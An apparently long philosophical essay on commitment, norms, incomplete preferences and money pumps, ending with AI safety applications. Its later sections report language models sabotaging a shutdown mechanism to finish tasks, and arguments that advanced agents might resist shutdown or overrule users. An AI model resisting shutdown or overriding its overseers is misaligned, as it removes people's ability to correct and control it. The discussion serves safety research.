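Schmid accepts that one individual can't act on another's goal without making it her own, but thinks that Pettit has overlooked goals that people share. When two pianists play a duet, each plays her part as a contribution to something they are doing together, not merely as her own part while the other happens to play hers. An observer who listed a separate goal for each pianist would miss why either of them has her goal.

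A sceptic can reply that a duet is only what the two pianists do. Schmid compares looking for something more to watching twenty-two footballers play for ninety minutes and then asking when the teams will start. He agrees that there is no extra agent, and even that each pianist has her own goal. He claims only that these individual goals depend on the shared one, so a theory that recognises only individual goals can't describe them properly.

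He supports this with a case from Annette Baier's work. Some passers-by join in pushing a car, and one of them suddenly feels detached from the effort. He still thinks of moving the car as *our* goal, but he no longer aims to help. If a shared goal were just a collection of individual ones, he couldn't think this. Schmid adds that a shared goal gives each participant a reason to do his part, and that talk of what he should do only makes sense if he might not do it. The case suggests that sharing a goal is different from each person's having it. But the detached man has stopped pushing, so he is not an example of someone *acting* on a goal that isn't his own, which is all that Pettit ruled out.

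Sen's own reply relies on norms rather than shared goals. In his example, a plane passenger is enjoying the sun in her window seat when the man beside her asks her to lower the shade so that he can see his computer game. She lowers it, though she thinks the game is silly. She isn't doing it for his welfare, since she thinks the game does nothing for it, and she hasn't adopted his goal of playing. According to Sen, she is following a norm of good behaviour that she approves of, and it limits how far she pursues her own goals. Sen (2005), in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, argues that people whose goals are already unselfish can also follow rules that restrain them. Peacock, in *Conclusion*, reads Sen as refusing to ascribe to such people any goal that underlies their choices.

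Much of the disagreement comes from the word "goal". Schmid defines it very thinly, as whatever has to be the case for someone to have done what she intended. The passenger has a goal in this sense, to lower the shade, and it is clearly her own. Pettit's argument is sound if he means only this. Sen means something the passenger would like to advance, such as staying in the sun or getting people to read the news, and lowering the shade advances no such goal.

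The remaining dispute is whether following the norm gives her a further goal, such as being considerate. If it did, we would expect her to look for chances to achieve it, perhaps by booking window seats next to people with laptops, and to be a little disappointed when nobody on a flight asked for anything. Pettit could describe the goal negatively, as never turning down a reasonable request, but then she could achieve it just as well by pretending to be asleep so that the man wouldn't ask.

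Some people do behave like that. In 2006 the psychologists Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes gave people $10 to divide with a stranger, then offered them $9 to leave without the stranger learning there had been money to divide. About a third accepted, although they could have kept all $10, or kept $9 and given the stranger $1. Their goal seems to have been to avoid disappointing anyone or looking mean, and they were willing to pay for it. A passenger who stays awake and lowers the shade when the man asks is harder to describe this way, because she is following a norm about how to answer requests, not trying to bring about an outcome. Sen seems to be right that her goal doesn't explain why she acts, though his claim is less radical than it sounded, because the goal she acts on is still her own.

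### Reasons to leave other reasons out

A norm that limits the pursuit of goals might do so by outweighing them, as when good manners count for more than enjoying the sun. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) that many commitments instead provide exclusionary reasons, which are reasons to disregard certain other reasons rather than reasons that outweigh them.

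Raz describes a soldier, Jeremy, whose commanding officer orders him to seize a tradesman's van. A friend gives him strong reasons to disobey. Jeremy admits that the friend may well be right but says it makes no difference, because a subordinate is not supposed to decide such things on their merits. In another example, Colin has promised his wife that he will consider only their son's interests when making decisions about the boy's education. The best school for the boy charges fees, so if Colin chooses it, he can't leave his job to write the book he badly wants to write. Because of his promise, he doesn't consider whether his son's education matters more than the book.

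A large penalty for breaking the promise can be outweighed, so it doesn't always lead to the same choice as excluding the book from the decision. Suppose the fee-paying school is better for the boy by 2 and the book is worth 5 to Colin. If he weighed everything except the promise, he would choose the free school. A penalty of 10 for breaking the promise lowers the free school's value to −5, so he chooses the fee-paying school, as he would if he excluded the book. But if he then has a much better idea for the book and its value rises to 15, the free school is worth 5 even with the penalty, and he should break his promise. If he excludes the book, he still chooses the fee-paying school, however much the book is worth.

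A penalty so large that no book would ever be worth it can also outweigh reasons the agent would still act on. Raz holds that exclusionary reasons have a limited scope. Jeremy's order excludes his own convenience and his opinion of the plan, but it needn't exclude everything, and he might refuse an order to shoot prisoners. If obedience has a weight of 10, enough small objections about the van will add up to 11 and he will disobey. If it has a weight of 1,000, small objections will never add up to enough to change his mind, but he will also shoot a prisoner if the death counts for only −500. Neither weight matches a soldier who ignores any number of minor objections and still refuses to commit murder.

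A more flexible function could fit Jeremy's choices and forecast many new ones. It could give the minor objections a weight of zero whenever there is an order, and their normal weight otherwise. Stephen Perry, another legal philosopher, proposed understanding Raz's idea in roughly this way, with exclusion as the extreme case of giving a reason less weight than usual. But to set the weights, an observer would have to know what the order excludes, and the objections would still get zero weight because Jeremy has an order.

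Colin's promise raises a further problem, because it concerns the reasons he acts for. Suppose the two schools are equally good for his son. Colin keeps his promise if he tosses a coin and it comes down for the free school, but he breaks it if he picks the free school so that he can write his book. Either way, the boy goes to the same school and Colin gets to write. A utility function can distinguish the two cases only if outcomes include his reasons, and then, as with the gangster and the honest customer, it restates the commitment without replacing it.

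Some exclusionary reasons do reduce to ordinary weighing. In a third example of Raz's, a friend tells Ann late one evening about an investment that she must accept or refuse by midnight. She refuses because she is too exhausted to trust her judgement, though she doesn't claim that the investment is bad. A decision theorist can say that tired people make expensive mistakes, so the expected value of deciding now is low. This explains Ann's choice well, since her tiredness matters only because it makes errors likely. It doesn't explain Colin's case if he is thinking clearly about his book.

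### Plans that settle a question

Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that plans bind people too, though this is less obvious because people can usually release themselves from their own plans. He concluded that intentions are a distinct kind of state, not some combination of desires and beliefs. If I merely want to play basketball this afternoon, that desire has to compete with my other desires. Once I intend to play, the question is settled unless something reopens it. I start thinking about how to get to the court, I stop considering invitations for the same time, and other people can rely on my turning up. Bratman thinks that creatures with limited time for thought need such states to coordinate with one another and with their own later selves.

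Michael Bratman uses a pair of video games to show that intending something differs from having it as a goal. An ambidextrous player plays both at once, steering a missile at a target in each. The games are linked so that she can't hit both targets, and she knows it. She can sensibly aim at both, since that improves her chance of hitting one. But it would be irrational for her to intend to hit both, because she would be planning on something she knows is impossible. So goals can rationally conflict in a way that intentions can't. A utility function can represent her by giving either hit the same high value, but it doesn't distinguish her goals from her intentions.

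Suppose someone can stop at only one of two bookshops on the way home, and each has a utility of 5 for her. She decides on the first. A defender of utility functions could represent this decision by adding a bonus of 1 for sticking to the plan, which raises the first shop's utility to 6. If she then hears about a small sale that raises the second shop's utility to 5.5, she still chooses the first because of the bonus.

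On Bratman's view she may also keep to her plan, but his explanation is that she doesn't reopen the question over something so minor. If she does reopen it, the plan has no weight of its own. Bratman insists on this because otherwise people could give themselves a reason to do something foolish just by deciding to do it, an objection philosophers call bootstrapping. So if she reconsiders, she should go to the second shop, since 5.5 is more than 5, unless changing course would itself be inconvenient. If a friend makes her think again, the model with the bonus therefore predicts that she still goes to the first shop, while Bratman's predicts that she switches. Real people may well do either, and they sometimes stick to plans out of stubbornness.

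Instead of appealing to the bonus, an economist could better reply that thinking takes time and effort. A habit of not reconsidering small matters can therefore be worth having, even if it sometimes means missing a sale. Bratman largely agrees, and assesses such habits partly by how well they serve people in the long run. This explains why stable intentions are useful. But when the shopper walks past the sale, she isn't weighing the time and effort of reconsidering against the likely benefit, because doing so would already be a way of reconsidering.

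Sticking to a plan despite temptation is harder to explain as a way of saving effort. In a later example of Bratman's, a pianist plays at a club every night and has dinner beforehand with a friend who loves wine. She knows that wine spoils her playing, so she plans to refuse it. When the friend offers her a glass, she now prefers to drink it, even after thinking about the concert. If she drank it, she would regret it by the next morning. Bratman proposes that sticking to a plan against one's present preference can be rational if one would later be glad to have done so and would regret having given in.

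Here too, a penalty for abandoning plans would keep her sober if, say, the wine is worth 3 to her at dinner and the penalty is 4. But the same penalty applies to pointless plans. Gregory Kavka imagined a billionaire who offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a mild toxin the next afternoon. The money arrives in the morning if she had the intention, and she keeps it whether or not she drinks. If avoiding the toxin's effects is worth 3 to her, the penalty of 4 makes her drink it even though she already has the money. Bratman thinks that this would be irrational, since she would never regret having left the toxin alone. (If she can foresee this, it is doubtful that she could form the intention, which is Kavka's puzzle.) A function could fit both cases by applying the penalty only to plans that she would regret abandoning, but that means building in Bratman's rule.

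*Making Up One's Self* (2002), a Harvard dissertation, argues instead that a past commitment determines what a person does only if she renews it when the time comes, by deciding afresh. On this view, the pianist refuses the wine because she decides again, at the table, to refuse it. No earlier decision can force her to refuse, but if she has to decide from scratch, she does so with the preferences she has at that moment, and they favour the wine. Bratman's account has the advantage of explaining how having planned could help her.

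### Norms as a separate term in the sum

The philosopher Joseph Heath keeps the idea of weighing but changes what the weights attach to. Heath (2011), in *Following the Rules*, modifies rational choice theory to include deontic constraints, which are rules that require or forbid kinds of act whatever the results. In standard decision theory an act has value only through its possible outcomes. Heath lets norms apply to the act directly. A simple way to write the idea is:

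V(a) = k × n(a) + Σ p(o|a) × u(o)

Here V(a) is the overall value of an act, and the agent chooses the act with the highest value. The second part is ordinary expected utility, where p(o|a) is the probability of outcome o given the act. In the first part, which is new, n(a) measures how well the act conforms to the norms the agent accepts, and k is how much she cares about conforming to norms in general. A review of *Following the Rules* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a "normative control system" that Heath models as a meta-preference and that covers etiquette and rules of reasoning as well as morality.

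In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose that both players accept a norm of cooperating and that breaking it takes 3 off the value of an action. If the other player cooperates, not cooperating is now worth 5 − 3 = 2, compared with 3 for cooperating. If the other player doesn't cooperate, not cooperating is worth 1 − 3 = −2, compared with 0 for cooperating. So both players cooperate without caring about each other's scores. Unlike Sen, Heath doesn't need to say that they act as if they had preferences they lack.

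A critic can get the same result by subtracting 3 from the utility of every outcome that a player reaches by not cooperating. Because the probabilities of those outcomes add up to 1, this always lowers the expected utility of not cooperating by exactly 3. Heath's agent therefore has an ordinary utility function as long as outcomes include the act that led to them. The large-penalty reply, which had trouble with Raz and Bratman, is correct here as a claim about fitting choices.

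Keeping the two parts separate still helps with prediction. A single function over acts and outcomes could assign any number to each combination, but in Heath's formula the penalty for breaking a given norm must be the same whatever the outcome. The formula also implies that someone who starts to care more about norms in general will become more careful about both promises and table manners. The two parts also change for different reasons. If the polite guest learns that her hosts are pleased when people finish the fruit, n changes and she takes the last apple, although she likes apples as much as before. Some designers of software agents store obligations separately from desires for much the same reason.

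Because the formula is a sum, a big enough reward can outweigh any norm with a finite weight. If the score for being the only one not to cooperate rises from 5 to 7, not cooperating with a cooperative partner comes to 4 in total, and Heath's agent stops cooperating with anyone she trusts to cooperate. Many people would likewise break many norms for a big enough reward. Describing Colin, or someone who would never break a promise for money, requires a two-stage procedure that first discards the forbidden acts and then picks the best of those left.

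Sen accepts that "as if" preferences can often reproduce choices like these too. But, as Schmid notes, he thinks they leave out something important about Japanese employees who literally work themselves to death. A company forecasting how many hours its staff will work can treat them as preferring to work. Anyone who wants to prevent the deaths needs to know whether the employees want the extra pay or think they owe it to their colleagues to stay, because higher hourly wages might lead the first group to go home earlier but have no effect on the second.

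## Options that cannot be ranked, and whether an agent needs a utility function

Some choices cast doubt on von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness axiom, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Suppose a graduate has offers of a legal career and a musical one, and after long thought she prefers neither. The law firm then adds $1,000 to the salary. She prefers the new legal offer to the old one but still doesn't prefer it to music, which suggests that she wasn't indifferent between the original two.

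Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. If she had been indifferent between the two careers, any improvement to one should have made her prefer it. The raise didn't, so she wasn't indifferent. No single utility function can represent her attitudes, because music would need the same number as both the original legal offer and the improved one, but the improved offer needs a higher number than the original.

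Two functions can represent her preferences better than one. Suppose that on one way of weighing everything she cares about, law scores 8 and music 5, while on another law scores 4 and music 9. The raise adds 0.1 to law on both. If she prefers an option only when both functions rank it higher, she prefers law with the raise to law without it, but prefers neither to music. A raise big enough to add more than 5 to both of law's scores would make her prefer law.

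### Ignorance, incomparability, parity and vagueness

Perhaps one career is better for her and she doesn't know which. Her preferences could then be complete, and she would only be ignorant of some of them. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) recounts an example the philosopher Ruth Chang uses to answer this objection. Someone has tasted both apple pie and lemon sorbet, and cares only about which tastes better to her. Neither tastes better, and although whipped cream improves the pie, the pie with cream still doesn't taste better to her than the sorbet. Since she is the authority on how things taste to her, there seems to be nothing left for her to find out. This is fairly persuasive, though people can be unsure even about their own tastes and change their minds after another taste.

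The lack of a common unit doesn't explain the difficulty either. Nobody has a single unit that measures both the enjoyment of watching television and the enjoyment of falling in love, but most people can easily rank them.

One of the three main explanations left is that the options are incomparable, meaning that no comparison between them holds. Chang's own view is that they are on a par, which is a fourth way for two things to compare, besides better, worse and equal. Incomparability and parity both conflict with the completeness axiom. Parity also doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. Law is on a par with music both with and without the raise, but the two legal offers are not on a par with each other. This doesn't violate the transitivity axiom, which is only about liking one thing at least as much as another.

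The third explanation, which John Broome defends, is vagueness. It may be indeterminate which career is better, just as it can be indeterminate which of two men is balder. Broome can keep all four axioms because each way of making "better" precise yields a complete ranking. The graduate's two functions represent two of these rankings, but nothing determines which is correct.

Chang prefers parity to incomparability partly because people facing such choices sometimes reasonably conclude that they have most reason to take one of the options, which would be hard to understand if the options could not be compared. She also doubts that a small improvement could turn two comparable options into incomparable ones. A hopeless musical career is clearly worse than a good legal one, and if we improve it a little at a time, we eventually reach one that is neither better nor worse. If Chang is right,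 the two careers are still comparable at that point. But this kind of reasoning fails for heaps of sand, so it may support Broome as much as Chang. Chang also thinks the graduate can give herself a reason to choose music by committing to it, which would help explain how people come to have personal projects.

If either Chang or the defenders of incomparability are right, choices reveal less than economists usually assume. Goodman points out that if Alice picks pie over sorbet, we can't conclude that she finds it at least as tasty, or predict that she would also pick pie with cream over sorbet. Goodman also argues that AI cannot resolve hard choices, because machine learning needs an objective that reduces everything to one number. That conclusion doesn't seem to follow, since a program could keep two scores for each option and report that neither option is better.

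Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, give each option an upper and a lower utility and show that even aggregate data on a population's choices can refute the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete. The test requires an instrumental variable, roughly a factor that varies independently of people's tastes. Beresteanu and Rigotti applied their methods to Ohio's 2018 midterm elections.

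### Money pumps

For many years, a common view in AI safety was that advanced agents would have utility functions anyway, because agents without them waste things they want. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the argument roughly like this:

1. Unless an agent's preferences fit an expected utility function, it is liable to end up worse off in some respect it cares about, and better off in none, than if it had acted differently.
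2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not let this happen.
3. So their behaviour will fit an expected utility function.

People who use this argument often add that such agents would probably gather resources and resist being shut down.

Money pumps are the main support for the first premise. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because each step up in prestige is worth $500 less in pay to her. But she prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because the $1,000 difference in pay outweighs the prestige. Suppose a dean charges her $1 a trade. She starts with the full professorship, pays to swap it for the assistant one, pays to swap that for the associate one, and pays again to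 get the full one back. She ends up with her original contract and $3 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

She could avoid this if she knew what was coming. She would see that the second trade leads to the third and stop after the first, having paid $1 for a post she prefers. But Gustafsson describes another series of offers that works because she looks ahead. The dean first asks for $1 to leave her contract alone. If she refuses, the dean will offer her the associate professorship for free, and if she refuses that, the assistant professorship. She knows that she would accept the last offer, since she prefers the assistant professorship to the full one. She would therefore accept the offer before it, since she prefers the associate professorship to the assistant one. So if she doesn't pay, she will end up as an associate professor. She would rather be a full professor with $1 less,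 so she pays, even though she could have kept her post for free by refusing all three offers.

She could try to escape by treating "a full professorship that I needlessly paid for" as a different and worse outcome. Gustafsson rules this out, arguing that a rational person would be indifferent to that difference. The argument against circular preferences is therefore strong. Levine's point about competition concerned only circular preferences, so it seems to support only this argument.

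The graduate's preferences don't form a cycle, but she can lose money too. Suppose she holds the legal offer with the raise. Somebody offers to swap it for the musical career, and she accepts because she doesn't prefer law. They then offer her the original legal offer in exchange for the musical career, and she accepts again because she doesn't prefer music. She now has a legal offer that pays $1,000 less than the one she started with.

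### Refusing what is worse than an earlier option

The academic's preferences require her to pay the dean, whereas the graduate's preferences only permit her to make both swaps. Thornley argues that the graduate can protect herself by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up law with the raise, she will refuse law without it and keep the musical career. Refusing doesn't leave her worse off by her own standards, because she doesn't prefer law to music.

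The policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, as long as those preferences are transitive and the agent knows which offers are coming and can predict its own later choices. If it did, the agent would have to reject some option B in favour of C, which it likes less, because B is worse than an option A that it turned down earlier. Because its preferences are transitive, C is also worse than A. The agent would have foreseen that turning down A led only to worse outcomes, so it would have taken A.

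Thornley adds that no theorem establishes the first premise of the argument about AI. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's involves losses. By the complete class theorem, only expected utility maximisers avoid policies that are worse in some circumstances and better in none, but the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness, so without a good argument for completeness, they don't apply to the graduate.

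Gustafsson thinks there is a compelling money pump for completeness, based on the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the outcomes the agent can still reach. The graduate's earlier, better legal offer therefore shouldn't matter. If a friend with the same preferences who never had that offer could rationally swap music for law, so could she. Thornley's policy violates this principle, but so do people who make plans and promises, and they do it all the time. Following the policy is also less demanding than keeping a promise can be, because she only has to pick one of two options that her preferences already allow. For forecasting what capable machines will do, it is enough that they could adopt such a policy and would benefit from it.

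The assumption of transitivity is harder to defend when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two sealed envelopes contains the legal offer and which contains the musical one. Somebody then adds $1,000 to the left envelope. Taking that envelope seems sensible, because it gives her the same chance of each career plus $1,000. But however the coin landed, she is comparing law plus $1,000 with music, or music plus $1,000 with law, and the extra money doesn't make the left option better in either case.

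Doody, in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, considers the principle that you shouldn't prefer one option to another that never does worse, which implies that the graduate shouldn't prefer the left envelope. Doody argues that any plausible decision theory for incomplete preferences that obeys this principle will violate transitivity, and so expose agents to money pumps. The graduate's two functions avoid this problem by violating the principle. If $1,000 adds 0.1 to either career, each function gives the left envelope an expected score of 6.6 and the right one 6.5, so she takes the left. That seems the better answer, though it means preferring an envelope that she knows doesn't contain the better career. Lederman (2024), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, raises another puzzle about uncertainty and incomplete preferences, proposes a new theory of such choices, and asks whether the puzzle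 shows that rationality requires completeness.

### Whether the gaps close

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, develops a more general rule under which an agent compares whole plans. The agent rules out any plan that is worse than another available one, then follows any remaining plan that wasn't already worse than an acceptable alternative at an earlier stage. The graduate may then end up with either music or the improved legal offer, but never the original legal offer. Petersen proves that agents who follow this rule never accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain, including in a wide range of cases where they are uncertain what will happen.

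But once the graduate has taken the musical career and refuses to swap it for the original legal offer, she acts just like someone who preferred music all along. If an agent kept doing this, its preferences might become complete in practice, a worry Petersen calls trammelling. This matters for Thornley's proposal to build AI agents with no preference between being shut down earlier and later, in the hope that they would use no resources to stop people from pressing a shutdown button or to get them to press it.

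Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water in a different direction. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it doesn't follow that it prefers hay or that it had to go that way. John Wentworth objected, in comments on Petersen's article, that for a shutdown button we care about what the agent actually does. If it happens to pick a plan in which nobody presses the button, it may then stop people from pressing it, just as an agent that wanted the button unpressed would. Petersen replied that other parts of Thornley's proposal are supposed to prevent this, and that an agent offered the same options again might choose differently.

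They are partly talking about different things. Within a single run, the agent could behave as though it had picked one of its utility functions at random at the start and maximised it from then on, so a utility function fits each run. But no single function fits many runs. When copies of the graduate choose between improved law, original law and music, some will take improved law and others music, which suggests a tie between those two. When the choice is between original law and music, some will take each, which suggests a second tie, yet all the copies prefer improved law to original law. Forecasting what the copies will do requires the whole set of functions. That offers little reassurance about a particular machine that has already settled on a plan, because it could still act as though it were maximising one function.

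Some gaps in an agent's ranking close when it faces choices it did not foresee. If the graduate swaps the improved legal offer for music, thinking the swap is final, and then unexpectedly gets the chance to swap music for the original legal offer, Petersen's rule requires her to refuse. But Petersen proves that some gaps must remain. If careers fall into groups, such that she can compare any two careers in the same group but none from different groups, she will always be able to choose freely among at least as many options as there are groups. For example, she would always be free to choose between the best legal career and the best musical one.

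The assumption about groups is strong, though. If a large enough raise would lead her to prefer law to music, then law with that raise is comparable with both music and law at the original salary, even though those two aren't comparable with each other. So her careers don't fall into separate groups, and the result doesn't apply to her.

### Lexical priority

An agent can have complete preferences and still lack an ordinary utility function. Suppose someone wouldn't lie for any amount of money, but picks whichever honest option pays more. Philosophers say that honesty has lexical priority over money for her, because dictionaries likewise compare words by their second letter only when the first is the same. We can represent her preferences by giving each outcome a pair of numbers, called a lexicographic utility. The first is 1 if she is honest and 0 if she lies, and the second is the amount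 of money. She prefers (1, 0) to (0, 1,000,000), and (1, 50) to (1, 0).

When choosing between gambles, she compares the chances of honesty first, and compares expected money only if those chances are equal. Her preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but they violate continuity, as do those of anyone for whom lying is infinitely bad.

Gustafsson finds only "almost a money-pump argument" for continuity. Suppose an agent violates continuity because she cares more about not lying than about any amount of money. She might pay a fortune to reduce the chance of a lie by one in a billion, but she would get something she wants in return. The drawback is that money affects her decisions only when her options carry exactly the same chance of lying.

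### Assistants that defer and shut down

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that a safe AI assistant needs uncertainty about what people want, incomplete preferences, and lexicographic utilities. ("Non-Archimedean" means that some differences in value are infinitely larger than others.) They start from the assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a robot tries to maximise a person's utility but has to learn that utility from her choices.

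In their version, the person knows her own utility function and sends the robot a list of her preferences between pairs of acts. The robot uses the list to work out how likely various utility functions are, and proposes a new act. It may then carry out the act, do nothing, or defer to the person, who can either allow the act or switch the robot off. She sometimes makes mistakes, especially when two acts are close in value.

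A simplified example shows how uncertainty affects whether the robot should defer to a person. Suppose the robot works for an online shop and proposes an immediate refund, which is equally likely to be worth 6 more than the current policy or 4 less. Acting on its own has an expected value of 1, and doing nothing is worth 0. Deferring to a person who never makes mistakes is worth 3, because she will allow the refund only if it is good. Deferring is worth 2 if she is wrong 20% of the time, but only 0.5 if she is wrong half the time, in which case the robot should act on its own. If the robot is certain that the refund is worth 6, deferring to someone who is wrong 20% of the time lowers the expected value from 6 to 4.8, so the robot should not ask.

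Benavoli and colleagues prove the general version of this. If a robot is unsure what its user wants and the user makes no mistakes, deferring is always optimal. If the robot is sure and the user does make mistakes, deferring is never optimal. A robot that treats its best guess as certain also won't defer to a user who makes mistakes, even if its guess is wrong. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 imperfect preferences to learn from, robots that relied on a single best estimate never deferred. The proofs assume that asking the user carries no penalty. With any penalty, a robot that is sure won't defer even to a user who makes no mistakes.

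Their second result supposes that a person with two utility functions makes choices by combining them, with weights that vary slightly between occasions. If the graduate weights her first function at 0.6 and her second at 0.4, law scores 6.4 and music 6.6, so she picks music. With weights of 0.65 and 0.35, the totals are reversed and she picks law. A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will treat these reversals as mistakes, and if it is certain about that function, it will overrule her.

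Benavoli and colleagues think that this makes current methods of training language models on human preferences flawed from the start, because they generally force people to pick one of two answers. If the robot instead lets the graduate say she can't choose, and learns both of her functions, deferring to her is never worse than its other options, provided she makes no real mistakes. Deferring isn't necessarily best, though, since some of the robot's options may also be impossible to rank. And by their first result, a robot that assumes a single function may still defer if it is uncertain enough. Allowing for incomplete preferences therefore looks helpful, but not strictly necessary, for a robot to accept supervision.

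The third result concerns shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Benavoli and colleagues want a robot that never prevents a shutdown when someone has ordered one, never causes one when nobody has, and otherwise does its tasks well. They also want its preferences about shutdown and about tasks to be independent, which implies that it adds a value for the shutdown decision to the value of its tasks. The shutdown value has to depend on the current instruction. If the training data omit the instruction, and people usually want the robot to keep running, it will learn to keep running even when they tell it to stop.

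If each task is worth 10 and obeying the instruction to shut down is worth 50, the robot will shut down when that means abandoning four tasks, but not when it means abandoning six. Enough tasks will outweigh any finite value for obedience. An infinite value doesn't work either, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 8, so the robot would have no reason to do its tasks well. Lexicographic utilities solve both problems. The robot first compares options by whether they obey the instruction, and considers the tasks only when the options are tied.

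This works within the model, where the robot only chooses whether to obey. The model doesn't cover robots that plan over time. Benavoli and colleagues note Thornley's point that such a robot might accept a loss now to gain control of the button later. They also concede that the guarantees about deferring fail if the robot and the person have different beliefs about the world, and they leave open how to build lexicographic utilities into a real system.

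Uncertainty about the effects of actions is a more basic difficulty. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a robot that gave lexical priority to not killing anyone might refuse to drive to get a coffee, since driving always risks a fatal accident. They think shutdown is easier because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences. But many ordinary actions, such as installing software or using a shared network, could slightly change the chance that a shutdown instruction gets through. A robot that compared those chances first would always choose the action with the lowest risk, however useless it was. Its designers could tell it to ignore any risk below one in a million, but then small risks would add up, as they did for the smoker. If a million independent actions each had a one-in-a-million chance of blocking an instruction, the chance that at least one did so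 would be about 63%.

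## Practices and virtues: acting well as a motive distinct from producing results

Benavoli and colleagues' robot obeys a shutdown instruction because its designers ranked obedience above every task. Chess players and mathematicians care about how they act as well as what they achieve, without anyone having to rank these concerns for them. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre explained their motive through the idea of a practice, a shared activity with its own standards for doing it well. Some writers on AI now want to build agents with similar motives, partly because they hope such agents would have less reason to seize power.

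### Practices and their internal goods

In *After Virtue*, MacIntyre (1981) imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who doesn't care about the game but badly wants candy. He offers her 50 cents' worth a week for playing and another 50 cents' worth if she wins, and he plays so that winning is difficult but possible. As long as candy is all she wants, she has every reason to cheat if she can get away with it. If she would win 30% of the time by playing honestly and 80% of the time by cheating, honest play earns her an average of 65 cents' worth of candy and cheating earns her 90.

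MacIntyre hopes that a child given candy to play chess will come to value what he calls the internal goods of chess, such as a particular kind of analytical skill and strategic imagination. She would then be cheating herself if she cheated to win, because that exercises neither. Candy, money and status are external goods, because chess is only one of many ways to get them. People can describe the internal goods of chess only by pointing to chess or games very like it, and MacIntyre thinks that anyone who lacks the experience of playing isn't competent to judge them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* adds that when one person gets more money or power, there is usually less for everyone else, but a well-played game can benefit the loser and anyone who later studies it.

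MacIntyre counts chess and farming as practices, but not tic-tac-toe or planting turnips, and he never draws the line exactly. *Missing the point?* (2026) notes that the internal goods of portrait painting include the painter's way of life as well as excellent portraits. Beginners at chess have to accept the standards by which others judge them, but experienced players can help change those standards. MacIntyre defines virtues as the acquired qualities that people need to obtain internal goods. Chess teachers, for instance, must be honest about their pupils' mistakes and judge all pupils by the same standards. Courage is also a virtue, because people who care about one another and a common cause must sometimes take risks for them.

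A utility function can fit the child at both stages. At first it depends only on candy. Later it might assign 3 to a fair win, 2 to a fair loss and 0 to a win by cheating, which predicts that she won't cheat even when nobody is watching. But these scores already rely on the idea of a fair game, and a fuller list would have to distinguish games she played well from games she played badly. Standards of good play change over time. Many nineteenth-century players admired daring sacrifices, and their successors learned to value slow improvements in position. A function based on the older taste would have made bad predictions about a player who adopted the newer one. A function that scored games by whatever standards players come to accept would avoid this mistake, but an observer would have to follow the practice to know what the function implied.

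### How good mathematics leads to more

In his 2026 essay in The Gradient, Grietzer takes up MacIntyre's idea and argues that rational people don't have goals, by which he means a final goal that justifies everything else they do. A mathematician can still have the goal of proving a theorem. If mathematics were valuable only as an exercise of reason, it wouldn't matter whether the proofs led anywhere. But it is also hard to explain its value solely by what it leads to, because good mathematics leads largely to more mathematics.

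His main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, who asks in *What is good mathematics?* (2007) whether anyone should try to define mathematical quality rigorously. A proof can be elegant, a theorem strong or an explanation clear, and a paper may do well by one measure and badly by another. But Tao notices that work that is good in one sense tends to lead to work that is good in the others, and he tentatively suggests that all the measures reflect a single underlying quality.

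Tao's case study is Szemerédi's theorem. According to the theorem, any set containing a fixed share of the whole numbers, however small, contains evenly spaced runs of every length (5, 11, 17, 23, 29 is a run of length five). Mathematicians found several very different proofs. Ben Green and Tao later used the theorem to show that the prime numbers contain such runs of every length, although the primes thin out too much for the theorem to apply directly.

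Grietzer thinks it gets Tao backwards to treat the number of elegant proofs and strong theorems as the real aim and Tao's broader sense of quality as a useful guide to producing them. He expects real excellences to support one another, much as being a healthy tiger now tends to make an animal a healthy tiger five minutes later. So if freedom reliably makes people richer, healthier and longer-lived, he takes this as evidence that freedom is worth valuing for itself, whereas consequentialists often conclude that it is only a means to these other things.

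Money is a problem for this view. It tends to produce more money, and it helps with health, education and long life, yet it is MacIntyre's standard example of an external good. Grietzer can reply that money lacks something else, since he presents his conditions as necessary but not sufficient. But then the causal connections alone can't determine what is worth valuing.

Results still matter in his theory. He argues that mathematical excellence exists only if it meets a "material efficacy condition", which requires that the best mathematics people could do is also, roughly, the mathematics that would most promote further excellent mathematics. An exception would arise if a billionaire promised to give $100 billion to mathematical research once the eminent mathematician Jacob Lurie had done some long division by hand. The long division would then help mathematics far more than its quality as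 mathematics would suggest.

### Promoting a thing in its own way

Where the condition holds, a mathematician who tries to do excellent work and one who tries to maximise the amount of excellent work in the world will usually choose the same problems, but they will disagree about whether to rig a hiring committee to help a promising field. Grietzer sums up the first mathematician's attitude as "promote x x-ingly". She promotes mathematics by doing mathematics well, as a kind person tries to make the world kinder by kind means.

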